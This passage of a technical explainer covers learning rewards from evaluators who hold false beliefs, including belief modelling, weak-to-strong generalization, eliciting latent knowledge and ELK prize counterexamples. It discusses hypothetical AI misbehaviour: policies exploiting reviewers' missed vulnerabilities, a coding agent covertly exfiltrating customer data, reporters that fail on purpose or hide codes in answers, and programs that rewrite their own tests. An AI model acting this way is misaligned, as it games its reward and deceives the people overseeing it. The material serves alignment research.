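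| Assisted evaluation | Helps the evaluator to form true beliefs | Correct if the help reveals the flaw |
| Lang and Forré's proposal | Models them separately | Correct if the simulated beliefs also miss it, and some other case shows how much it matters |

#### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first of these alternatives in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stood in for a human supervisor and the strong one for a future system that exceeds human abilities. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

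(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students generally outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4, trained with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an extra training term reinforced its own confident answers. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although all were trained to imitate their supervisors. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

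These models are long out of date, but the reasons a student might ignore errors are still relevant. Suppose a supervisor labels programs as safe or flawed and makes mistakes at random 30% of the time. The most likely label for each program is still the correct one, so a student that learns the most likely label will outperform its supervisor. A reward learner also has to estimate the size of the penalty for a flaw. If the code reviewer misses half of all vulnerabilities at random, valid programs with a vulnerability get −2 half the time and 3 otherwise. Their average rating is 0.5, so the inferred penalty is 2.5 instead of 5. The penalty still has the correct sign, but it may be too small to stop a harmful shortcut from looking worthwhile.

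Consistent errors are worse for both kinds of learner. If the reviewer always catches unsafe handling of user input and always misses memory errors, a capable student can learn that pattern. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that future models could imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because pretraining data contain so much human behaviour. Weak-to-strong generalization becomes less reliable as models get better at representing human mistakes, but Lang and Forré's method depends on that ability.

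*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) later tested the usual training process on unreliable demonstrations and preference comparisons, simulated with small language models and people working under time pressure. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations still helped, but then training on the comparisons brought no further improvement. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to decide when to replace a demonstration with the model's own answer, then fine-tuning again on the revised set.

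One possible reason is that a mistaken comparison then spoils only one training example, whereas in preference training a consistent mistake becomes part of the objective, and training keeps optimising the policy for it. The result is evidence against treating unreliable comparisons as correct, but it doesn't favour belief modelling in particular, since refining the labels doesn't require explaining why the evaluator was wrong.

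#### Easy cases and assisted evaluators

Easy-to-hard generalization avoids the evaluator's false beliefs by training only on cases where the evaluator has none. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. This held for several measures of difficulty, and even when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the model's representations, a method close to what Lang and Forré propose.

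For the code reviewer, an easy set might be o1 to o4, where all the beliefs were true. These four programs determine all four weights, so the learner needs no simulated beliefs. The approach is limited when a feature never appears in an easy form. A weakness that emerges only from the interaction of many files may have no small version that a reviewer could recognise, and then the ratings of easy programs don't determine its weight. Someone also has to decide which cases are easy, and an evaluator who has missed a flaw will often think the program was easy to judge.

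Belief modelling could also draw on the difficult cases, provided the simulated beliefs are accurate there. Using these cases matters most when there are few easy ones. If the reviewer had judged only o1 to o3 correctly, the mistaken rating of o5 would supply the missing fourth equation.

Assisted evaluation changes the evaluator's beliefs instead of modelling them. An AI assistant might point to the faulty line in o5, changing the reviewer's beliefs from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1) and lowering the rating from 3 to −2. In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. These methods have the advantage of leaving the evaluator better informed and able to form new opinions about what they learn. But *Confirmation Bias* (2026) argues that the evaluators' own knowledge may explain some earlier successes.

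A developer could combine assistance with belief modelling by including the assistant's comments in the observation. The adapted model would then have to predict how much the reviewer trusted those comments. If the assistant wrongly tells the reviewer that o5 is safe, the simulated beliefs should include that false reassurance, while λ̂ should still contain the flaw.

### Adjusting for unreliable judgements

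A less ambitious remedy is to estimate how reliable each judgement is, without modelling what the evaluator believed. Such estimates seem much needed. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared a human preference dataset with the preferences predicted by several well-regarded reward models. More than a quarter of the data showed little or no agreement with these models. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the reward models, since they also learn from human feedback and can share its biases.

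*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where the researchers expected annotators to be unreliable, the resulting preference models valued important properties, such as factual accuracy, more highly than existing methods did. The researchers say developers could easily add the adjustment to RLHF or to direct training on preference pairs.

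The simplest way to make such an adjustment is to let β, the consistency in the Bradley-Terry formula, vary from one comparison to the next:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(o, o′) · (G(ξ) − G(ξ′)))

If β is 0, the evaluator is guessing and the choice has no effect on the learned reward. The larger β is, the more strongly the choice counts as evidence. Suppose an annotator can't check the claims in two medical answers and picks the more fluent one. With a constant β, the learner gives fluency more weight than accuracy. If β is near 0 for that pair, the learner relies instead on other comparisons, where the annotator could check the facts.

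This requires one number per comparison, which is far easier to obtain than a full description of the evaluator's beliefs. The developer could base it on the annotator's expertise, the time they took or their score on questions with known answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use disagreement among annotators. Their method treats pairs that divide annotators differently from pairs on which everyone agrees, which they say existing methods fail to do.

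Disagreement among reviewers is a good sign of random error but cannot reveal a mistake everyone makes. If ten reviewers all overlook the vulnerability in o5, they will prefer it to o4, and their choice will score as highly reliable on a measure based on disagreement. A test of the reviewers' expertise would do better if it covered that kind of vulnerability.

Even a correct reliability estimate discards information that a belief model could use. For example, the reviewer rates o5 at 3 and o4 at 0, but the true returns are −2 for o5 and 0 for o4. With β = 1, the reviewer will choose o5, the worse program, about 95% of the time. No positive β can explain a consistent preference for the worse option, so the learner can do no better than set β to 0 and drop the pair. A learner given the reviewer's beliefs could instead use the choice as evidence about how much the reviewer values validity relative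 to syntax errors. The reliability adjustment takes less work and is safer when other comparisons cover the same values, but it doesn't help when the evaluator's only relevant judgements are mistaken.

### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

The methods so far concern beliefs about behaviour that has already happened. But when evaluators judge short clips, as they often do, their expectations about the rest of the episode also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* develops a formula for this case.

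The formula uses the advantage of an action. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and let V^π(s) be the expected return from following π from the start. The advantage is the difference:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

An earlier account of preferences assumes that people compare clips by the total advantage of the actions in them, on the assumption that the agent will behave optimally afterwards. The new model replaces the optimal policy with π_belief, the policy that the evaluator imagines the agent will have after training. For two clips σ⁺ and σ⁻, and with α in the role of β,

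P(σ⁺ preferred to σ⁻) = σ(α · (sum of A^π_belief over σ⁺ − sum of A^π_belief over σ⁻))

where the σ in front of the bracket is the usual logistic function, and later steps count for less if the return discounts the future.

The paper illustrates the consequences with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a risky one that leads to a state where the agent either wins or loses. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the agent loses with probability p, the risky action is worth 1 − 2p on average. An evaluator who believes the agent plays perfectly puts p at 0 and prefers the risky action. If the trained agent actually loses 70% of the time, following this preference gives an average return of −0.4, whereas the safe action would have given 0. Too little confidence in the agent also lowers the return. If the evaluator expects the agent to lose 70% of the time but it would actually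 lose only 10%, training teaches it to play safe and gives up an average of 0.8.

This raises the question of what evaluators ought to believe. The researchers take a fixed set of clip pairs and consider every possible way of labelling them. Some labelling leads to the best policy that training on these pairs can produce, and the ideal beliefs are those that would make an evaluator choose these labels. They then define the agent-labeler disagreement for a state and action as the distance between the evaluator's Q and the ideal one:

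|Q^π*_belief(s, a) − Q^π_belief(s, a)|

The theory bounds the loss in the trained policy's return in terms of this disagreement, starting with the case where the evaluator is wrong about a single state and action. It uses a simple setting with a finite table of states and one-step clips. In synthetic experiments, policies usually did best when the simulated evaluator's beliefs were closest to the ideal, and assuming an optimal agent was often a mistake. The ideal is to assume optimal behaviour when preferences are unlimited and noise-free and the agent can represent any policy, but real training has limited data and imperfect agents.

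Nobody could calculate the ideal beliefs in practice, and the researchers don't suggest trying. But priming had a statistically significant effect in their human study, which suggests that developers can at least influence evaluators' beliefs through what they tell them beforehand. Writing better instructions would take much less work than modelling each evaluator's mind. The effect also means that careless instructions can change the ratings unintentionally, and that labels from an early, clumsy version of an agent may be wrong for a later, skilled one.

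In Lang and Forré's method, the simulated beliefs must also include what the evaluator expects to happen after a clip ends. Suppose a clip ends with a car driving steadily along the edge of a cliff, and the evaluator rates it poorly because they expect the car to fall. If ε̂ represents only what the clip shows, the learner will attribute the low rating to the route and penalise that route even in complete trajectories where the car arrives safely. If ε̂ also represents the expected fall, the learner can penalise falling instead.

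### Testing the whole procedure

Lang and Forré did not run their procedure from start to finish, and apparently nobody has published a full test of it since. They suggest beginning with synthetic humans (simulated evaluators whose values and beliefs the researchers know). The learner would have to get the beliefs from a pretrained model, unlike in Lang and colleagues' toy experiments.

For code review, researchers could start with programs whose flaws they know, choose a list of reward weights, and write rules for which flaws the synthetic reviewer misses. They would compute the ratings from these weights and beliefs, and hide both from the learner. Training policies on four different rewards would then separate the possible sources of error:

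| Reward for the policy | Hypothetical true return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning, ignoring beliefs | −2 |
| Proposed method, with simulated beliefs | 1 |
| Same method, with the reviewer's exact beliefs | 2 |
| The true return itself | 3 |

With these invented numbers, the proposed method would recover three fifths of the gap between ordinary reward learning and the true return. Errors in the simulated beliefs would account for another fifth. The last fifth would remain even with perfect knowledge of the beliefs, because the ratings are ambiguous or the features are translated inexactly. If instead the third policy did no better than the first, improving the belief prompt would not help.

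Adding a neutral prompt as a control would show whether any gain came from modelling the reviewer.

The strength of this test depends on how the researchers build the synthetic reviewer. If they prompt the capable model to act as a student programmer and then use the same prompt to produce ε̂, the simulated beliefs will match the reviewer's almost by construction, and success will be little evidence about human reviewers. Using a weaker model from a different family as the reviewer would make the test harder. So would using rules based on records of what real reviewers missed, since those records would include oversights that no language model shares.

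Researchers could run a first experiment without training a policy. Wen and colleagues knew which answers and programs were correct and recorded people's verdicts on them, so each verdict directly reports one belief. Researchers could use these verdicts to test a belief prompt with a probe for correctness. If the prompt works, the probe's reading should rise for the wrong outputs that people accepted and stay low for the ones they rejected. An equal rise for both groups would mean that the prompt had made the model more likely to represent wrong outputs as correct in general, without capturing which errors people fail to notice.

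## What goes wrong when the model knows more than the evaluator

Lang and Forré's approach requires one pretrained model to supply both λ̂ and ε̂, which place conflicting demands on it. To supply λ̂, the model must detect every flaw in a trajectory, including those the evaluator missed, but to supply ε̂ it must represent the same behaviour without the missed flaws. A more capable model has more information that must be excluded from ε̂, and prompts, narrower inputs and earlier checkpoints do not reliably exclude it.

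### What a partial leak does to the learned weights

The code reviewer rated program o5 at 3 because they missed its vulnerability. Suppose the simulated beliefs are right about the other four programs but contain a trace of this flaw, with strength α:

ε̂(o5) = (α, 0, 0, 1)

At α = 0 the imitation is perfect, and at α = 1 it treats the reviewer as having noticed the flaw. Least squares on all five ratings gives these weights:

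| α | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −5.49 | −2.35 | 0.51 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | −8 | −4.33 | −2.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.9 | −5.24 | −3.65 | −1.36 | 5.36 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

A partial leak can do more damage than a complete one. For any α between about 0.19 and 0.96, the learner gives simplicity a negative weight, although the leak concerned only vulnerabilities. At α = 0.5, the correct weights would predict a rating of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for o5, but the reviewer gave it 3. The learner narrows this gap by raising the weight on validity, which it can largely offset in o2 and o4 with a bigger penalty for syntax errors. In o3, the weights on simplicity and validity have to add up to 4, so simplicity falls by as much as validity rises. A policy trained on these weights would favour convoluted valid code, with an inferred return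 of 6.33, over simple valid code, with 4, although the reviewer values them at 3 and 4 respectively.

At α = 1, the simulated beliefs about o1 and o5 are identical, so the error stays in the vulnerability weight.

The size of the prediction errors is a poor guide to where the leak is. At α = 0.5, the worst prediction is for o2, which is off by 1, while o5 is off by only 0.67. A developer who discarded o2 as an outlier would get weights of −10, −5.33, −4 and 8, in the table's order. Adding a case the reviewer understands works better. If the developer adds one more program that is valid and has none of the other features, and the reviewer judges it correctly and rates it 3, the weights become about −4.9, −2.5, 0.2 and 3.8. The weight on simplicity is then positive again, though still too small.

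Without o1, the leak is harder to detect. The other ratings fix the weight of validity at 3, so the rating of o5 requires α · v + 3 = 3, where v is the weight of a vulnerability. Any α above 0 therefore forces v, which would otherwise be undetermined, to be 0, just as a complete leak does. Even the slightest leak makes the simulated beliefs span all four features, so the stand-in passes the test for completeness, and its weights fit every rating exactly. But the stand-in no longer covers the reviewer's model, and this can't be detected from the ratings.

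The formula for the uncertainty of inferred returns offers some protection when the leak is small. If the ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of v is about 166 at α = 0.01, which is large enough to show that the estimate is unreliable. When the leak is complete (α = 1), the standard error is only 1.7, so the ratings look like fairly good evidence that the reviewer doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

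### When the probe predicts approval

Even perfect simulated beliefs may not be enough if the model also represents how much the evaluator would approve of the model's input. This is an inference from Lang and Forré's definitions.

Suppose the representation has a fifth entry, the rating that this reviewer would give. For o5, the two descriptions are

ε̂(o5) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 3) and λ̂(o5) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 3)

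The weights (−5, −2, 1, 3, 0) fit every rating and give o5 its true return of −2. The weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) also fit every rating but give o5 a return of 3. A policy trained with the second set would maximise the reviewer's approval, as ordinary RLHF does.

The difference between the two lists, (−5, −2, 1, 3, −1), gives 0 for every simulated belief but −5 for the true description of o5. It therefore belongs to the ambiguity, and the stand-in is incomplete by definition. When the ambiguity arose because o1 was missing, the developer could remove it by collecting another rating. No further rating can help here, because the fifth entry equals the reviewer's rating of any observation the developer might choose.

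Whether the learned return follows value or approval then depends on regularization. If the learner puts a share t of the return on approval and the rest on the four features, the squared size of the weights is 39(1 − t)² + t². Ridge regression with a tiny κ minimises this at t = 39/40, so o5 gets a return of about 2.9. If the model encodes approval at a tenth of the scale, approval needs a larger weight, t falls to 0.28, and o5 gets −0.6. The result depends on how prominently a neural network encodes approval, which is not evidence of what the reviewer values. A developer could try to find the approval direction and remove it from both representations. This requires programs with known flaws that the reviewer missed, because approval and value differ only on those programs.

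The problem disappears if the fifth entry measures how good the program, as the representation describes it, would seem to someone who sees and understands everything. In the simulated beliefs, o5 has no vulnerability, so the entry is 3. In the capable model's description, o5 has the vulnerability, so the entry is −2. The weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) then give the true return of every trajectory. This is the one-feature "goodness" model, which was useless when the developer had to specify it but would be very useful if a pretrained model computed it.

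But the imagined reader would need to have the reviewer's own values. If the model's idea of a well-informed reader subtracted only 2 for vulnerabilities, the entry for o5 would be 3 − 2 = 1. This mistake would not show up in the ratings, because they depend only on how good the programs seem to the actual reviewer.

### Human simulators and direct translators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an earlier version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is about getting AI systems to report what they know. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. That sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If it does, the prediction model must in some sense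 know this, because otherwise it could not have predicted the video.

The proposed solution is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the prediction model's internal computations. People can supply answers only for scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI tampers with the camera in an obvious way. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these scenes:

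- The *direct translator* converts what the prediction model knows into human concepts and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that answer.

They disagree only when something fools the person. If the training answers contain any mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces them.

In reward learning, a probe on the actual features corresponds to the direct translator, and a probe on approval corresponds to the human simulator. Accurate simulated beliefs help the direct translator because they account for the reviewer's mistake about o5. The actual features then fit the ratings as well as approval does, but no better. With a leak, approval fits better. For any α above 0, no weights on the four features alone fit all five ratings, and the only perfect fit is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which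 puts all the weight on approval.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a formal treatment. They describe the environment as a graph of causes and effects that includes the AI's answers and its training reward. An answer is honest if it states what the AI itself considers most probable. The evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An AI is robustly capable if it always finds the policy that earns the most reward, however the conditions change. Two of their theorems concern what such an AI learns:

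- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI ends up giving the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the same thing can still happen, provided the training method has no preference among robustly capable AIs.

Their example of the second case is an AI that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find.

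Modelling the evaluator's beliefs accurately would in effect move a reward learner from the first situation to the second, where failure is possible but no longer certain. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely failure is, and it covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. A method that also examines internal representations could favour the honest solution. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI gives true answers exactly when it is honest. Correct feedback can therefore reward honesty during training, but it can't guarantee honesty elsewhere. Their analysis assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of translating between ontologies.

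### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that then held a contest for solutions. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. The table includes some remedies from the original report.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
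|---|---|---|
| Penalise reliance on the predicted video, or on too many activations | The simulator needs the video, while the translator needs what caused it | A person's belief may depend on fewer activations than the truth does |
| Penalise reporters that work with many prediction models | A simulator needs only the video, which any good prediction model supplies | The reporter checks which model it is attached to and fails on purpose with the others |
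| Compress the prediction model's state first | The compressed state may contain too little to reconstruct what a person would see | The compressor simulates the person and keeps only their beliefs |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | A simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too quick to notice | A small change in activations may mean a big change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
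| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that people cannot check |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger models | Updating a translator may be easier than replacing it with a simulator | A stronger model may represent the world in a new way that is easier to handle by simulation |

A series of robberies illustrates the idea behind penalising abrupt changes. In each one, the robber puts a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the camera no longer catches the movement. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

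Another proposal is relevant to whether a model could represent the approval of a fully informed evaluator. Developers would train the model on the judgements of a series of evaluators, each more careful than the last, and hope that it generalises to one who is always right. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is only slightly more careful than the best one in the data and can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's place in the series doesn't solve this, because a request for the millionth evaluator's judgement is unlike anything in training and the model could respond in strange ways.

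Giving evaluators AI assistants creates a similar problem, because the reporter might learn to simulate the assisted evaluator. The approach works if assisted evaluators always reach the truth, or if simulating them is harder than translating directly, but the Alignment Research Center knew of no argument that either would hold.

These counterexamples follow a deliberately strict standard, under which failing in one plausible world is enough to reject a remedy, so they don't show how often a remedy would fail in practice. For instance, the Alignment Research Center was unsure whether the counterexample to compression is computationally feasible, and expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

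Experimental results are somewhat more hopeful. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) built 12 datasets and used them to fine-tune language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The models therefore still represented the truth in a simple form, at least for errors that the researchers had trained into them.

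When a model is prompted to simulate an evaluator's beliefs, its middle layers can still represent the truth, so representations taken from them can include facts the evaluator doesn't know. If later layers follow the model's answer more closely, a developer could take the representations from one of those instead. But that same layer must also represent the truth when the model processes a trajectory without the prompt.

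### Harms that no evaluator notices

A developer cannot tell from ratings how much an evaluator minds a harm that the evaluator never recognises. For example, a coding agent might write programs that send customers' data to an outsider, and disguise this so well that no reviewer notices. To learn how much the reviewers mind this harm, the developer has to show them an obvious case of it.

A program that does the same thing openly will get a bad rating, but the learner can apply the full penalty to the disguised version only if the capable model represents both versions in the same way. Suppose the model has one feature for "sends data to an outsider" and another for "sends data in a way people would notice". The open program has both features, while the disguised program has only the first. If the open program's rating implies a total penalty of 5, ridge regression splits it equally between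 the two features, so the disguised program gets a penalty of 2.5. A developer who can build both versions can check for this in advance by comparing their representations.

Nobody can show reviewers an open version of a harm that nobody has thought of, but reviewers may still recognise its consequences. Christiano and colleagues point out that people needn't understand how a camera was tampered with if they can find out that the diamond is gone. Similarly, a reviewer who has never heard of an attack can still say how bad it is for customers to lose their data. The learner could then penalise the attack through its outcome, provided the trajectory is long enough to include that outcome or the model can predict it.

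Better tools can also make a hidden fact visible. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But access to the data is sometimes not enough to understand it. In their other example, a drone measures its surroundings with a laser scanner, and a person can receive the scanner's full output and still have no idea what objects it shows.

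#### Proofs that people cannot check quickly

In mathematics, AI systems already produce work faster than people can check it. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems written by leading experts in their fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, but that one it had earlier been confident about turned out to be wrong. The Sociable reports that when the First Proof team tested systems including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review.

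In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, team member Mohammed Abouzaid describes AI errors that no human author who understood the vocabulary would make. Such errors make it harder for reviewers to know where to look. For the second round, the organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days of intensive review. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to the article.

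A reward learner that used a reviewer's first impression of such a proof would have the same problem as with o5. Modelling the reviewer's belief would help only if the capable model represented the error. These systems expressed confidence in proofs that failed, so they may not have represented the errors, although confident wording doesn't rule out a representation in the activations.

Formal verification can take over part of the reviewer's job. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems. Willison (2026) notes that they came with versions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a reader then has to check that twelve formal statements express the intended claims, instead of reading 249 pages. Peer review had not yet started. This approach requires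 an exact definition of success, which is possible for a theorem and for some properties of software, but not for most of what evaluators care about.

### Concepts missing from the rated observations

The capable model may represent something that never occurs in the rated observations, for example because only a later policy can produce it. Suppose a fifth feature of a program is "rewrites its own tests", and no rated program does this. A valid, simple new program that rewrites its tests has λ̂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Ridge regression gives the fifth feature a weight of 0, so the program gets a return of 4, the same as if it had left its tests unchanged.

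The developer can detect such cases without understanding the new concept. Let P be the projection onto the span of the simulated beliefs, which keeps the part of a representation that the rated observations can account for. The remainder is

r(ξ) = λ̂(ξ) − P(λ̂(ξ))

For the new program, r(ξ) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). A cautious learner could subtract a penalty proportional to the length of r(ξ). With a penalty of 5 per unit, the program's return falls from 4 to −1, and the policy will avoid rewriting tests until a reviewer has judged an example. The penalty also discourages new behaviour that the reviewer would have liked, so the developer should use large remainders mainly to decide what to show the reviewer next. A new rating helps only if the reviewer recognises what is new about the program.

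Leakage weakens this check. Without o1, accurate simulated beliefs contain no vulnerability, so a vulnerable program has a remainder of length 1 and the check flags it. With any leak in o5, the remainder is 0, so the check misses the program. The developer would then have to rely on the uncertainty formula, which gives little warning when the leak is large.

### Policies that exploit errors in the simulated beliefs

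Leaks do more harm once a policy trains on the resulting reward. With a complete leak in o5, the learned penalty is too small to deter the policy from using the shortcut, which adds 3 units of simplicity and one vulnerability. A valid program that uses the shortcut has a true return of 1 but an inferred return of 3.5, compared with 3 for a plain valid program, so the policy starts to use the shortcut.

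The reviewer also misses the flaw in the new program and rates the program 6. If the flaw leaks again, least squares on the six ratings reduces the penalty for a vulnerability to about 1.7 and raises the weight of simplicity to 1.8. The program's inferred return is then almost exactly 6, so after one round of new feedback the learner rewards the program for how it looks to the reviewer, as ordinary RLHF would.

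Lang and Forré suggest fitting the probe only where ε̂ models the evaluator correctly, which would prevent this. If the fit leaves out o5 and the new program, the ratings of o1 to o4 give the correct weights, and the new program's return is 1.

The difficulty is deciding which ratings to keep. The fit can point to the wrong program, as it did with o2. Asking reviewers what they noticed in programs with known flaws is more reliable, but the developer needs to repeat this with samples from each new version of the policy. This is because the policy moves towards programs on which the simulated beliefs are wrong. Simulated beliefs that were accurate for 98% of the original programs may be accurate for far fewer of the programs the policy has learned to write. If the developer cannot find the flaws in those programs either, this check also fails, and the safest course is to stop training on the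 inferred return until someone can find them.
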